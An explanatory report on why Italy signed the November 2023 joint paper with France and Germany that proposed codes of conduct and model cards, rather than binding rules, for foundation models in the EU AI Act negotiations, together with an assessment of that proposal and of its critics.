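# Italy's backing of self-regulation for foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations

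## What was being negotiated when Italy took its position?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, then had to agree on the text. By autumn 2023 they had settled much of it, but one of the hardest points left was what to do about foundation models. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many different tasks. The usual example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before negotiators hoped to finish, the Italian government of Giorgia Meloni joined France and Germany in a paper opposing binding rules for such models.

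### A law built around uses

The Commission's proposal sorts AI by what people do with it. It forbids a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes no mandatory duties on minimal-risk systems. The main duty for limited-risk systems is disclosure. For example, a chatbot's users must be told that they are talking to a machine. Most of the law's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or part of a product, listed in one annex, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in another. The provider is then responsible for the quality of the training data and must make human oversight possible and manage any remaining risks.

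All of this depends on intended use, and a foundation model has no particular one. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, a legal analysis from late in the negotiations, points out that general-purpose AI would therefore have escaped the high-risk class altogether under the Commission's text. If a company adapted someone else's language model to rank patients in an emergency room, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on every duty in the class. But because another firm trained the model, the company could hardly vouch for the training data or supply the technical documentation. The analysis calls compliance very complicated, perhaps impossible, unless the law also covers the upstream developer. There is also a gap when someone uses a model directly, such as a judge asking ChatGPT for help with a case, because no company has adapted the model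 for that use.

The same analysis also includes points in the other side's favor. Regulating one kind of technology, whatever its use, departed from the Act's design, and strict rules on a technology burden its development more than rules on its applications do. According to the analysis, neither the Council nor Parliament explained this departure in the recitals (the law's statement of reasons). The governments that objected in November 2023 had therefore identified a real weakness.

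### The three starting positions

The Commission's 2021 text contained no rules written for foundation models. The Council was the first to take up the subject, and its position changed as its presidency passed between member states every six months. The law firm Taylor Wessing traces the changes from draft to draft. In late 2021, Slovenia added an article that kept general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone put it to a use that the Act covered. In the first half of 2022, France, whose government later led the resistance to rules, proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems. The Czech presidency that followed wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk requirements.

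The Council unanimously adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. Meloni's government, in office since that October, was among those that agreed to it. The position added an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems, meaning products that can serve many purposes. It left the Commission to adjust the requirements later through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation.

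Parliament voted on its own version on 14 June 2023 and went a good deal further. Its Article 28b, in the text that the European Parliament (2024) later published in the Official Journal, applied to every provider of a foundation model, with no threshold of size or capability and no exemption for open-source release. Before putting a model on the market, the provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
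- use only datasets under proper governance, with checks for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and show this through testing and model evaluation;
- reduce energy use and make it measurable;
- write documentation good enough for downstream companies to meet their own duties, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years;
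- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI had further duties, including adding safeguards against illegal output and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

The Spanish presidency, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, compared the Council's and Parliament's texts in a note of 28 November, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023). The Council wanted to regulate the system and leave the details for later, while Parliament wanted to regulate the model before it went into any system and to write the duties into the law itself. The presidency thought the same concerns lay behind both texts. This is a diplomat's interpretation, but it does explain why a compromise looked possible in October.

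### How three governments could hold up the law

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final text in trilogues, closed meetings where the Council presidency speaks for all the member states. Between these political rounds, staff from the institutions go through the text in technical meetings. The presidency needs a mandate for what it offers from the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the governments' ambassadors to the EU meet. Before seeking that mandate, it consults national officials in a working party, in this case the one on telecommunications. If enough governments turn against a proposal there, the presidency has no position to offer Parliament.

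The number of states needed to block a law depends on the Council's voting rule. According to the Council of the EU's guide *Qualified majority*, a law passes if at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents can therefore block a law if there are at least four of them and they hold more than 35% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

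*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) set the population shares for Council votes in 2023 at 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy. Together the three had 47.07%, which left the other 24 states with about 53%, well short of the 65% needed for a qualified majority. But blocking a law takes at least four governments, so the three needed one more. Any other state would do, and even Malta, with 0.12% of the population, could have completed the minority by abstaining. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that no qualified majority for statutory rules was in sight. That conclusion rested on these figures and on the fair assumption that three such large states would find a fourth.

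Italy's share of the EU population mattered, though less than its size suggests. France and Germany alone hold 33.75%, just under the 35% threshold. Without Italy, they would have needed at least two more governments with a little over 1.25% of the population between them, and Denmark and Malta would have been enough. With Italy, they were already over the population threshold. Italy's signature also mattered politically, because it turned a Franco-German objection into the common position of the EU's three largest economies.

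### The tiered approach

Negotiators held political trilogues on 14 June, 18 July and 2–3 October 2023, and left foundation models for the fourth, on 24 October. A week before that meeting, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (17 October 2023) outlined the Spanish presidency's "landing zones" for a deal. The presidency proposed replacing Parliament's uniform duties with duties for three groups. All foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" models would have more, and general-purpose systems "at scale" would also have extra duties. The presidency suggested setting the threshold for scale at 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users. Providers would have to show that they respected copyright law in training. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise all this and could, as a last resort, suspend a model.

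The sketch already included codes of conduct, which providers would use to work out how to comply with duties that stayed binding. On the day of the trilogue, the European AI Forum, an industry body, and three companies, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha, responded to the presidency's plan with a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023).

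After the meeting on 24 October, a tiered deal seemed within reach. By Taylor Wessing's account, Parliament's side gave up on applying the same rules to every model and accepted that the heavier duties would fall on the most powerful ones, most of which came from outside Europe. It is less clear who first proposed the tiered approach. According to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* (2023), a European Parliament official credited the Commission; the Spanish presidency turned the idea into a draft.

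The governments had not yet agreed to any of this and had been asked only for early feedback on an outline. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) recorded that nobody had yet defined what made a model "high impact", the label that had replaced "very capable". The presidency planned to draft the text after the meeting and only then ask the ambassadors for a revised mandate, in time for the next trilogue on 6 December. On 30 October, the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome to coordinate their approach to AI.

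The Spanish draft followed on 5 November. All providers of foundation models would have to document what their models could and could not do, and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of high-impact models would also have to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) and submit to audits. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a commentary hostile to the three governments, describes the stricter tier as requiring red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside audits afterwards. A plan for enforcement followed two days after the draft. The Commission alone would investigate breaches of some of the duties on foundation models, and could demand access to a model to do so, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations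 on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

Parliament and the Council both assumed that there would be a top tier, but they were still arguing over who should define it. The Council wanted the Commission to do it through secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself because it thought lawmakers should make such an important decision.

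### The break of 9 and 10 November

That assumption lasted less than a week after the draft. Governments probably withdrew their support in the Council's telecommunications working party on Thursday 9 November, and the Spanish presidency then met Parliament on Friday the 10th with nothing it could promise. Published accounts tend to merge these two meetings. Taylor Wessing reports that governments spoke against any rules for foundation models at the working party, and that Parliament's representatives ended that same meeting two hours early, but Parliament has no seat in the working party. Table.Media (2023) reported on Monday 13 November that the talks that broke off were Friday's technical trilogue, and that Parliament's team walked out because the presidency had no clear mandate.

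The objectors wanted the law to regulate AI systems according to their risk, not the models underneath. Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral feared that rules on models would hold them back while American and Chinese rivals pulled further ahead, and their governments took up the argument. This competition argument is weaker against the tiered draft than against Parliament's original text, because the tiers would have put the heavy duties mainly on the leading American companies and left smaller developers with documentation and copyright duties. The objection in principle, that the law should regulate only the uses of AI, applied to both texts.

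Italy's role in these two days is less clear than that of France or Germany. The Brussels news service Euractiv, which broke the story on 10 November, described the opposition as French, with support from Germany and Italy, and repeated this in *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Other reports from the time do not mention Italy. *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, names only France and Germany. Just before the next technical meeting, on 14 November, Mangin, in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, wrote of "several" states and named the same two. A week later, Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* stated that all three had already distanced themselves from the Spanish approach, but for this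 it referred readers to the bulletin with Mangin's article, which does not name Italy.

At most, this shows that Italy sided with France in the working party. No account quotes an Italian delegate or gives an Italian argument from the meeting. When TIME later asked the three governments' representations in Brussels to explain their positions, the French and Germans sent statements, but the Italians did not reply in time. The German statement gave only the views of "Germany and France".

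The talks stalled but did not collapse, and the negotiators kept to their schedule of technical meetings. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP the following Wednesday that on the Friday of the walkout he would have given the Act a 10% chance at best. Time was also short. Belgium was to take over the presidency in January, and a text that was not ready by about February 2024 might have to wait until after the European elections in June. Meanwhile, the two sides' positions had moved apart. On 14 November the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak told TIME that the Council now seemed to want "basically nothing" for smaller models and perhaps transparency for the bigger ones, which she called unacceptable.

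Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was on the other side of the talks as one of the two rapporteurs negotiating for Parliament. On 15 November he suggested a possible compromise in which the rules on foundation models would be taken out of the Act and left to a future AI body and to implementing acts. He added that delegating them was not what Parliament wanted.

Three days later, on Saturday 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, which proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions, instead of legal obligations. Agence Europe called it a U-turn. It did reverse the tiered approach of October, but it was a smaller change from the position the Council had adopted in December 2022 with Italy's vote, which also placed rules on general-purpose systems and none on the models themselves.

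## What did the joint paper propose, and would it have worked?

The joint paper would have required every developer of a foundation model to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works and what its limits are. Everything else in the plan was optional or left for later. The plan would probably have led to more model cards, but nobody would have had the power to make a developer improve a bad one.

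*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, by Italy, France and Germany, is a non-paper, an informal document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. It is two pages of bullet points in rough English ("instoring" is apparently the French *instaurer*, to introduce). The heading lists Italy first, but the text doesn't show which government wrote which part.

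### From uses of AI to model cards

The governments based their position on the design of the Commission's proposal. In their view, the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks come from how people use AI systems. They therefore separated foundation models from the general-purpose AI systems built on them. They accepted legal rules for the systems, with technical detail set by European standards, as in EU product-safety law. For the models, they opposed "un-tested norms". Without giving a reason, they also opposed any two-tier approach, which ruled out the Spanish presidency's tiered draft.

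Instead they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles agreed in the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of large advanced economies that includes all three countries. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers, including having outsiders test their systems, looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons, protecting their models from theft and publishing a report with every significant release. The joint paper would have made only a version of the reporting compulsory.

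The G7 code is also voluntary. The G7 governments offered it as guidance while they developed "more enduring" rules, and promised monitoring tools that did not yet exist. The joint paper proposes self-regulation "in the meantime", which suggests that this arrangement was temporary too. But the G7 code is for the most advanced systems, so it is an odd template for governments that opposed a special tier for the most advanced models.

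The other template, Article 69 of the draft Act, was less demanding. In the French presidency's May 2022 version (Council of the European Union, *Texte de compromis de la présidence*, 2022), it encourages providers to voluntarily apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. It also allows a single company to write its own code. The joint paper does not specify who would write the codes for foundation models, so companies might also have been allowed to write their own under its proposal.

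The governments called the model card "the mandatory element". It had to cover "some level of transparency and security" and explain the model's functioning, capabilities and limits, following best practice among developers. The governments listed examples of what the industry already did, not a minimum set of contents: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, a rough measure of its size), the intended use, possible limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. Google researchers introduced model cards in 2019 and they were already in wide use, according to *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), a critique by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Parliament's version of the documentation would also have covered data sources, foreseeable risks, measures against them and benchmark results.

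### One poor model card, from publication to penalty

Suppose a developer releases a language model with a brief model card listing the number of parameters, the intended use, and the fact that the company tested the model for bias and security. The test results were bad, and the card omits them.

A developer that publishes any model card has arguably met its only compulsory duty. Whether a card with little detail is a breach depends on the code of conduct, which did not exist yet and which the developer might have helped to write.

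An AI governance body "could" then check the card, but would not have to. Italy, France and Germany did not propose giving it the power to demand the test results, examine the model or order a correction. If it did not check, enforcement would depend on other companies, which would have an easy way to report breaches. The paper mentions no such channel for researchers, users or campaign groups. A firm that builds on the model may notice that it performs worse than the card suggests, but would be less willing than a competitor to report the developer, which is its supplier.

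Under the joint paper, the authority would make a suspected breach public without having to establish it first. This is the toughest part of the plan, though critics mostly said little about it. The paper contains nothing about the developer's right to reply. The publicity could hurt a start-up looking for customers more than a modest fine would, while a company whose model is already widely used might be little affected.

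Developers would face no fines during an observation period, whose length the governments left open. After that, they could be fined only for repeated breaches of the transparency requirements that they failed to correct. A developer could therefore avoid a fine by adding missing results after a complaint, then publish another incomplete model card with its next model. Poor security would not lead to a fine unless the developer also concealed it in the card.

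If enough uncorrected breaches accumulated, an analysis and an impact assessment would follow, and then a sanction system "could" be introduced. The paper does not specify who would decide this or whether it would take a new law. A new law could take a long time, since the AI Act itself had been under negotiation for more than two and a half years. Penalties also do not normally apply to conduct from before they existed, so the developer would probably never be fined for this card, and the earliest possible fine would be for a later one. A developer that published no card at all would clearly have broken the rule, but it would face the same sequence.

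In *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (Open Future, 2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. It is not quite that, since publishing the card was a real duty, though the requirements for its quality were much weaker.

Some press accounts describe a different plan. An early Reuters story, carried by Euronews, said the commitments would be voluntary but binding on "small and large" providers that signed up, and that a European authority would monitor them in the future. The paper has no sign-up and requires a card for "each foundation model", whatever the developer's size. Agence Europe also described the governance body as European, but the paper does not. Euronews' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* also said Parliament planned to bind only the major providers at first, whereas Parliament's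 June text covered all providers. The later version in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes the paper directly and has none of these claims.

The early story may be based on an earlier draft or a conversation with officials, but it still includes a reason for rejecting tiers. The governments reportedly feared that if the rules bound only the big, mostly American providers, customers would trust the smaller European ones less.

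### Does the risk lie in the application?

Two days before the paper, Arthur Mensch of Mistral had argued for regulating only the uses of foundation models. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch compared the models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but the law bans only the malware. He argued that a model not yet put to a use is likewise only an engine, and that nothing in how it behaves justifies a new kind of rule.

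Mensch has a point that harm happens where a model is applied, but the company applying it may not be able to prevent that harm. The developer chooses the training data and the design, which strongly affect how accurate, biased or secure the model is. A company that builds on the model can reduce these faults, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged, but it has to start with what the developer made. The comparison with C is also weak, because nobody can look up what GPT-4 will answer the way a programmer can look up what a line of C will do.

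The three governments seem to have partly accepted this. They wanted the codes to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", and they put red-teaming on the list for model cards. Neither makes much sense if all the risk comes from applications.

Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues' *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023), an open letter from Italian AI researchers dated 26 November, considers the problem from the perspective of small firms. Its signatories include the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, the research foundation FAIR and more than a hundred individuals, most of them at Italian universities and institutes. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers abroad, also signed.

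The researchers pointed out that most generative models come from large companies outside Europe. Without rules for those companies, they argued, small and medium-sized European firms would carry the whole burden of complying with the AI Act, with no control over the models inside their products. Rules on the developers would therefore protect European industry. The researchers wanted these rules to be light but certain. They said experience had amply shown that model cards and voluntary codes were insufficient, but gave no examples. They also asked the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules on generative models, although it had just signed a paper opposing such rules.

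Their argument applies most clearly to a company that adapts a language model for an emergency room and cannot vouch for its training data. A model card with the results of a bias study would help, but it would not let the company check the data. If the developer also states on the card that the model is not meant for medical decisions, it has done what the plan requires, and the company would have no right to ask for more.

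The governments had a partial answer, because they accepted rules for general-purpose systems. A company like OpenAI would have had legal duties for its chatbot, so the Future of Life Institute went too far when it wrote that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". But the paper does not list those duties. It is also unclear whether a firm that pays for access to GPT-4 and builds its own product on it is buying a model or a system, a distinction that is crucial for the small firms the researchers discussed.

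Even some allies of the three governments wanted something stronger than model cards without sanctions. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 AI companies, agreed with the governments that the Act should focus on applications. But it warned that firms using a poorly documented model for high-risk purposes face a liability "that they cannot adequately manage", which would discourage them from using such models. It wanted a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for developers. Six technology associations opposed the proposed criteria for "high impact" models in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), but they wanted the Act to include a formal mechanism for developers to share information with the companies that use their models.

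### Would developers have had a reason to comply?

Parliament's co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, thought the plan would not work. He told the Italian news agency ANSA that it contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules" (Briganti, 2023, *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*). Benifei wanted "clear obligations" backed by sanctions, at least for the most powerful models, and cited that month's turmoil at OpenAI as a sign of how unstable the companies behind them could be. A parliamentary official told Euractiv more bluntly that the paper was "a declaration of war".

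"No incentive" is a little too strong. Business customers want documentation, and developers would have risked bad publicity and perhaps, eventually, sanctions. But these pressures work best on companies that customers can easily leave, and the Future of Life Institute expected the market to be too concentrated for that. It also recalled that X, formerly Twitter, had withdrawn from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation and that the Commission could not stop it. That precedent applies to the voluntary parts of the joint paper's codes but not to the card, which was compulsory.

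In Verfassungsblog, Jascha Bareis asked how a rule can be mandatory without enforcement or a sanction, which is a fair question even about the card. Bareis also wrote that the plan had no external check. This overlooks the governance body, but its check would have been weak because it was optional and the body had no stated powers.

Amnesty International's objection was broader. In its *EU* (2023), secretary general Agnes Callamard called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies use to avoid binding rules. She accused the three governments of bowing to the industry and pointed to the harm that AI does in policing, welfare and border control, above all to migrants and other marginalized groups. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) presented her statement as a response to the joint paper. The statement is stronger as a criticism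 of the governments' motives than of their mechanism, because policing, welfare and border control are uses of AI, which the governments wanted to keep regulating by law. Callamard did not discuss model cards or why duties on developers would prevent these harms.

### Untested rules and the cost to newcomers

The best argument for the joint paper is that the proposed rules were "un-tested norms". Lawmakers were writing them in a few weeks for a technology that was changing fast, and a mistake in an EU law takes years to undo. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, told Reuters that the legal terrain "has not yet been defined". Industry groups objected to the proposed top tier specifically. The German AI Association found classification by computing power inflexible, and 33 industry representatives declared in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting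 chance* (2023) that "high-impact" models "cannot be measured".

This is a serious objection to the stricter tier, because nobody knew which models would be dangerous or how to tell. The presidency responded by proposing to let the Commission update the thresholds, in a note the Council of the EU circulated on 28 November. The objection is much weaker against documentation duties, since developers had been writing model cards for four years. Self-regulation of foundation models was also untested. The governments wanted an impact assessment before anyone introduced sanctions, but did not ask for one before relying on codes of conduct.

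Supporters also feared that compliance would cost new companies more than established ones. DIGITALEUROPE, citing Commission data, said a firm with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market under the Act. That figure is for AI products, not foundation models, so the joint paper would not have lowered it. If the Italian researchers were right, the paper would have made it harder for small firms to limit that cost.

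The evidence is thinner for model developers themselves. The German AI Association warned of "prohibitive costs" but gave no figure. The French and German business federations, Medef and BDI, also backed the joint paper, according to *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, a post by Don't Spy EU, which campaigned against the paper. The federations accepted basic transparency duties but worried that developers would give away trade secrets if they disclosed how they used protected training data. A small developer with few lawyers and one valuable model has good reason to worry about this.

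That is an argument for treating small developers differently, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* concluded. The alliance welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that build models, but wanted outside assessors to examine the large, dominant ones. It proposed to identify these by computing power and numbers of end users and business users. Italy, France and Germany rejected tiers, so their proposal would have given OpenAI and Google the same relief as Mistral.

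## Why did Italy sign, and what parts did Urso and Butti play?

Italy probably signed the joint paper mainly to align with France and Germany, with which it had just agreed to work more closely on AI. No Italian minister seems to have explained the signature in public, so this is an inference from the timing and from what ministers said before and after. Adolfo Urso, the enterprise minister, hosted the meeting where the three governments coordinated their approach. Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in Meloni's office, spoke for Italy in the Council. On 5 December he reportedly asked for the sanctions on foundation models that the joint paper had put off.

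### Two offices

Urso heads the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, which runs industrial policy. Butti is responsible for innovation in the prime minister's office and leads its department for digital transformation, according to Astorri's *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Decode39, an English-language news site about Italian politics, describes him as the member of the government "in charge of all things digital".

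Butti is more likely than Urso to have handled the AI Act in the Council. He represented Italy when the EU's telecommunications ministers met on 5 December 2023, the day before the decisive trilogue. But attending one meeting doesn't prove that he led Italy's work on the Act, and officials and diplomats do most of a government's negotiating in Brussels.

At a hearing on 14 May 2024, transcribed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 12* (2024), Urso told senators that he had also contributed to the negotiations as minister. He gave two examples, the Rome meeting with France and Germany and the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Neither was a Council meeting, and the summit was not an EU event. Urso may well have influenced Italy's position, but these examples are not evidence that his ministry was in charge of it.

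Neither Urso's testimony nor the press coverage of the joint paper names the person who approved it for Italy. Urso's ministry is a plausible guess because of its contacts with Paris and Berlin.

### Urso in Rome and at Bletchley Park

On 30 October 2023 Urso hosted Robert Habeck and Bruno Le Maire, the German and French economy ministers, in Rome. The three countries had met in this format once before, in Berlin in June, to discuss critical raw materials. The main subject in Rome was AI. Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* reported that the ministers also met representatives of Italian, French and German industry.

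The Italian Embassy in Paris published their joint communiqué in full in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale (Roma, 30 ottobre)*. The ministers welcomed the progress on the AI Act and asked for an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach" that would spare companies unnecessary paperwork. Most of the text is about industrial policy. They wanted simpler procedures for projects involving several countries and more venture capital for start-ups. They also backed a European consortium that would develop language technologies and foundation models, with easier access to computing power, data and testing facilities.

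The joint paper of 18 November has "innovation-friendly" in its title and makes the same complaint about burdens. But the communiqué contains nothing about codes of conduct or model cards, and the ministers did not ask to exempt foundation models from binding rules. Habeck, who came closest, wanted "innovation-friendly" regulation that included general-purpose AI, with rules "where specific risks arise in application", and said he was closely aligned with his two colleagues. Urso spoke more generally of a "shared vision" and of making policy "hand-in-hand with industry". He announced that Italy was working on its own AI provisions.

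The Rome meeting therefore shows that Italy had joined a common front on AI policy, but not that the three countries had already agreed on self-regulation. The Spanish presidency had not yet circulated the draft they later opposed.

The Bletchley summit opened two days later. Urso was due to attend sessions on the misuse of AI models and on what policymakers could do about it, according to Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)*. In his speech, as quoted by Business24, an Italian business channel, he called for binding rules on "complex systems", like those President Biden had introduced and the EU was preparing. He said the rules should ensure that someone analyzed the risks in advance and looked for ways to reduce them, settle who was responsible for what, and protect privacy and intellectual property.

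Urso could have signed the joint paper seventeen days later without contradicting himself, because he had said "systems" and the paper opposed binding rules only for models.

But the rest of the speech makes it unlikely that he had this distinction in mind. Urso warned that complex systems had shown capabilities that surprised even their developers, which is a worry about models more than about the products built on them. The American order he praised requires developers to share safety test results with the government. The EU rules in preparation on 1 November followed the tiered approach, which covered models. Taken at face value, the speech supports that approach better than it supports the joint paper.

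Urso also welcomed the G7's new code of conduct for AI developers as a step in the right direction, and evidently saw no conflict between a voluntary code and binding law. It is hard to know how much weight to give the speech, since ministers often write summit speeches to suit their hosts. Still, it is one of the few detailed statements on AI rules by an Italian minister from those weeks, and a listener would not have expected from it what Italy signed.

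### Butti's committee and fund

Butti's documented work in 2023 was mostly domestic. At the end of May his department was assembling a group of experts to update Italy's AI strategy, Class Editori reported. In the autumn he told ANSA that he had signed the decree appointing the members of a new AI strategy committee. According to Decode39's account of the interview, he was also considering which body should regulate AI in Italy, and favored a foundation because it could raise money more nimbly.

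He also announced an AI fund for small and medium-sized companies, together with the National Cybersecurity Agency and the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. The fund was supposed to reach €800 million. In the same interview he talked about the G7's guidelines for developers of advanced AI, which Italy would have to promote worldwide once it took over the G7 presidency in 2024.

None of this amounts to a position on foundation models. ANSA's 23 November report on the joint paper (Briganti, 2023) quoted neither Butti nor Urso. The only Italian politician in it was Brando Benifei, who attacked the paper from the other side of the negotiations. There is no sign that Butti helped write the paper. His first known statement on the subject came in December, after two weeks of criticism in Italy.

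### Burdens on companies and ties with Paris and Berlin

The three governments' official reason for the joint paper was that excessive regulation would burden companies and stifle innovation. The ministers expressed this concern in their Rome communiqué, and Briganti gave it as the reason for the paper. But Briganti added that the issue was dear "in particular" to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and did not mention a specifically Italian concern.

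It is also unclear whether rules on foundation models would have burdened many Italian companies. In his Senate testimony, Urso described an economy of small and medium-sized manufacturers and worried about how to get them to use AI. These companies mostly buy models or products built on them, so they would have gained from better information about those models, as the Italian researchers argued in their open letter. Urso also told the senators that setting rules early would make Europe competitive, because companies would not have to stop and correct course later. He said this after the Act had passed, when he had reason to praise it, but his argument is nearly the opposite of the joint paper's warning against "un-tested norms".

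The industrial alliance is a better explanation. Italy had begun meeting France and Germany in a new three-way format, which Urso valued highly. In Rome he called it "a winning formula" and said that the meeting had sent a message to the EU and its other members. The three countries were also coordinating on raw materials, where they hoped to invest, stockpile and buy together. Italy gave up little by signing a paper on AI, and refusing might have damaged a partnership that it wanted for other reasons. In May 2024 Urso still counted the trilateral meeting among the stages that had shaped the EU's rules for companies, and told the senators that Italy had been a protagonist.

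The press coverage also fits this, since it mostly presents Italy as a supporter of France. The Italian newspaper L'Indipendente (2023) listed Italy's representatives with the French and Germans among the objectors in the telecommunications working party on 17 November, the day before the joint paper, but gave no separate Italian argument. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* names only France and Germany in its retrospective account of the dispute.

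No document yet records an Italian official saying that Italy signed for the sake of the alliance. The case for this motive is circumstantial, but it is stronger than the case for any other motive specific to Italy.

### The G7 presidency and hopes for Italian models

Italy was about to chair the G7, and Meloni wanted to make AI governance a priority of its presidency. In Rome, Urso promised to take the three countries' discussion to the G7. At Bletchley, he announced that Italy would propose a "leap in quality" beyond the code of conduct the G7 had just approved. He told ANSA he hoped for a global alliance on AI rules, like the one on climate. A plan to base EU policy on the G7's principles would have raised the profile of a process Italy would soon lead.

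This may have made the joint paper more attractive in Rome, but it doesn't explain why Italy would oppose binding rules. The G7 code could equally have served as a guide to legal duties. Japan's presidency had produced the code without asking the EU to give up its law, and Urso had praised both binding rules and the code in the same speech.

Italy also hoped to have foundation model developers of its own, which may have given it another reason to oppose rules on them. The Rome communiqué supported European foundation models, and Butti's fund was meant to help Italian companies. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that at an event in 2024 he said he wanted start-ups to be able to stay in Italy to do research and sell their products there. By then the planned public money had grown to about €1 billion. In 2025 Astorri's interview with him appeared under a headline calling for an Italian AI champion.

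Most of this evidence comes too late to show what the government was thinking in November 2023. The fund was for companies working with AI in general, and nobody at the time connected it with the joint paper. No Italian company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha was visibly involved in the debate.

Italy had a public research project on an Italian large language model, run by the foundation FAIR. Its coordinator, Roberto Navigli of Sapienza University in Rome, signed the researchers' open letter, the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. A publicly funded professor has different interests from a start-up founder, so his signature doesn't show what an Italian company like Mistral would have wanted. But the government could hardly have claimed that Italy's model builders all supported the joint paper.

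### Lobbying and a divided business community

There is strong evidence of lobbying for France and Germany but almost none for Italy. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, collected much of it. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. After a dinner at the Élysée, the founder of another French start-up, Dust, marveled that he could suggest something one week and hear the head of state announce it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate only the application of models, and this became the German government's position.

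Corporate Europe Observatory's only evidence that Italy was lobbied is the Rome meeting, which it presents as the climax of the lobbying campaign. It names no Italian company and reports no private meeting with Urso or Butti. Industry representatives were in Rome that day, but the communiqué does not identify them, and nobody has published what they asked for. L'Indipendente wrote that the politicians' objections echoed those of business lobbies. The objections were similar, but that does not prove that the lobbies had lobbied the politicians.

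Some lobbying in Rome may have gone unreported, partly because fewer people were looking for it there. Corporate Europe Observatory drew on research by the Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany, but cited no Italian equivalent. On the available evidence, companies may have influenced Italy's position indirectly, by persuading the French and German governments, which Italy then joined.

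Italian business had no single position for the government to adopt. Confindustria, the main employers' federation, belongs to BusinessEurope, the European umbrella group for such federations. BusinessEurope's *The AI Act’s Final Stretch* (2023), published on 29 November, argued that the law should regulate AI according to its use and warned against rushed rules for foundation models. In a footnote, BusinessEurope said that Confindustria "has not found a common position among its members" on these issues, but gave no reason. Perhaps companies that build or sell AI wanted fewer duties while companies that buy it wanted more information, but this is a guess.

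Medef and BDI, the French and German counterparts of Confindustria, had backed the joint paper's approach. In Italy the support came from a narrower group, the technology association Anitec-Assinform. Its director general, Eleonora Faina, signed a statement that DIGITALEUROPE published on 23 November. The signatories endorsed "recent moves by Member States" to require only transparency from foundation models. Her signature is clear evidence that part of the Italian technology industry liked the government's position, but not that the industry brought it about, since the statement came five days after the joint paper.

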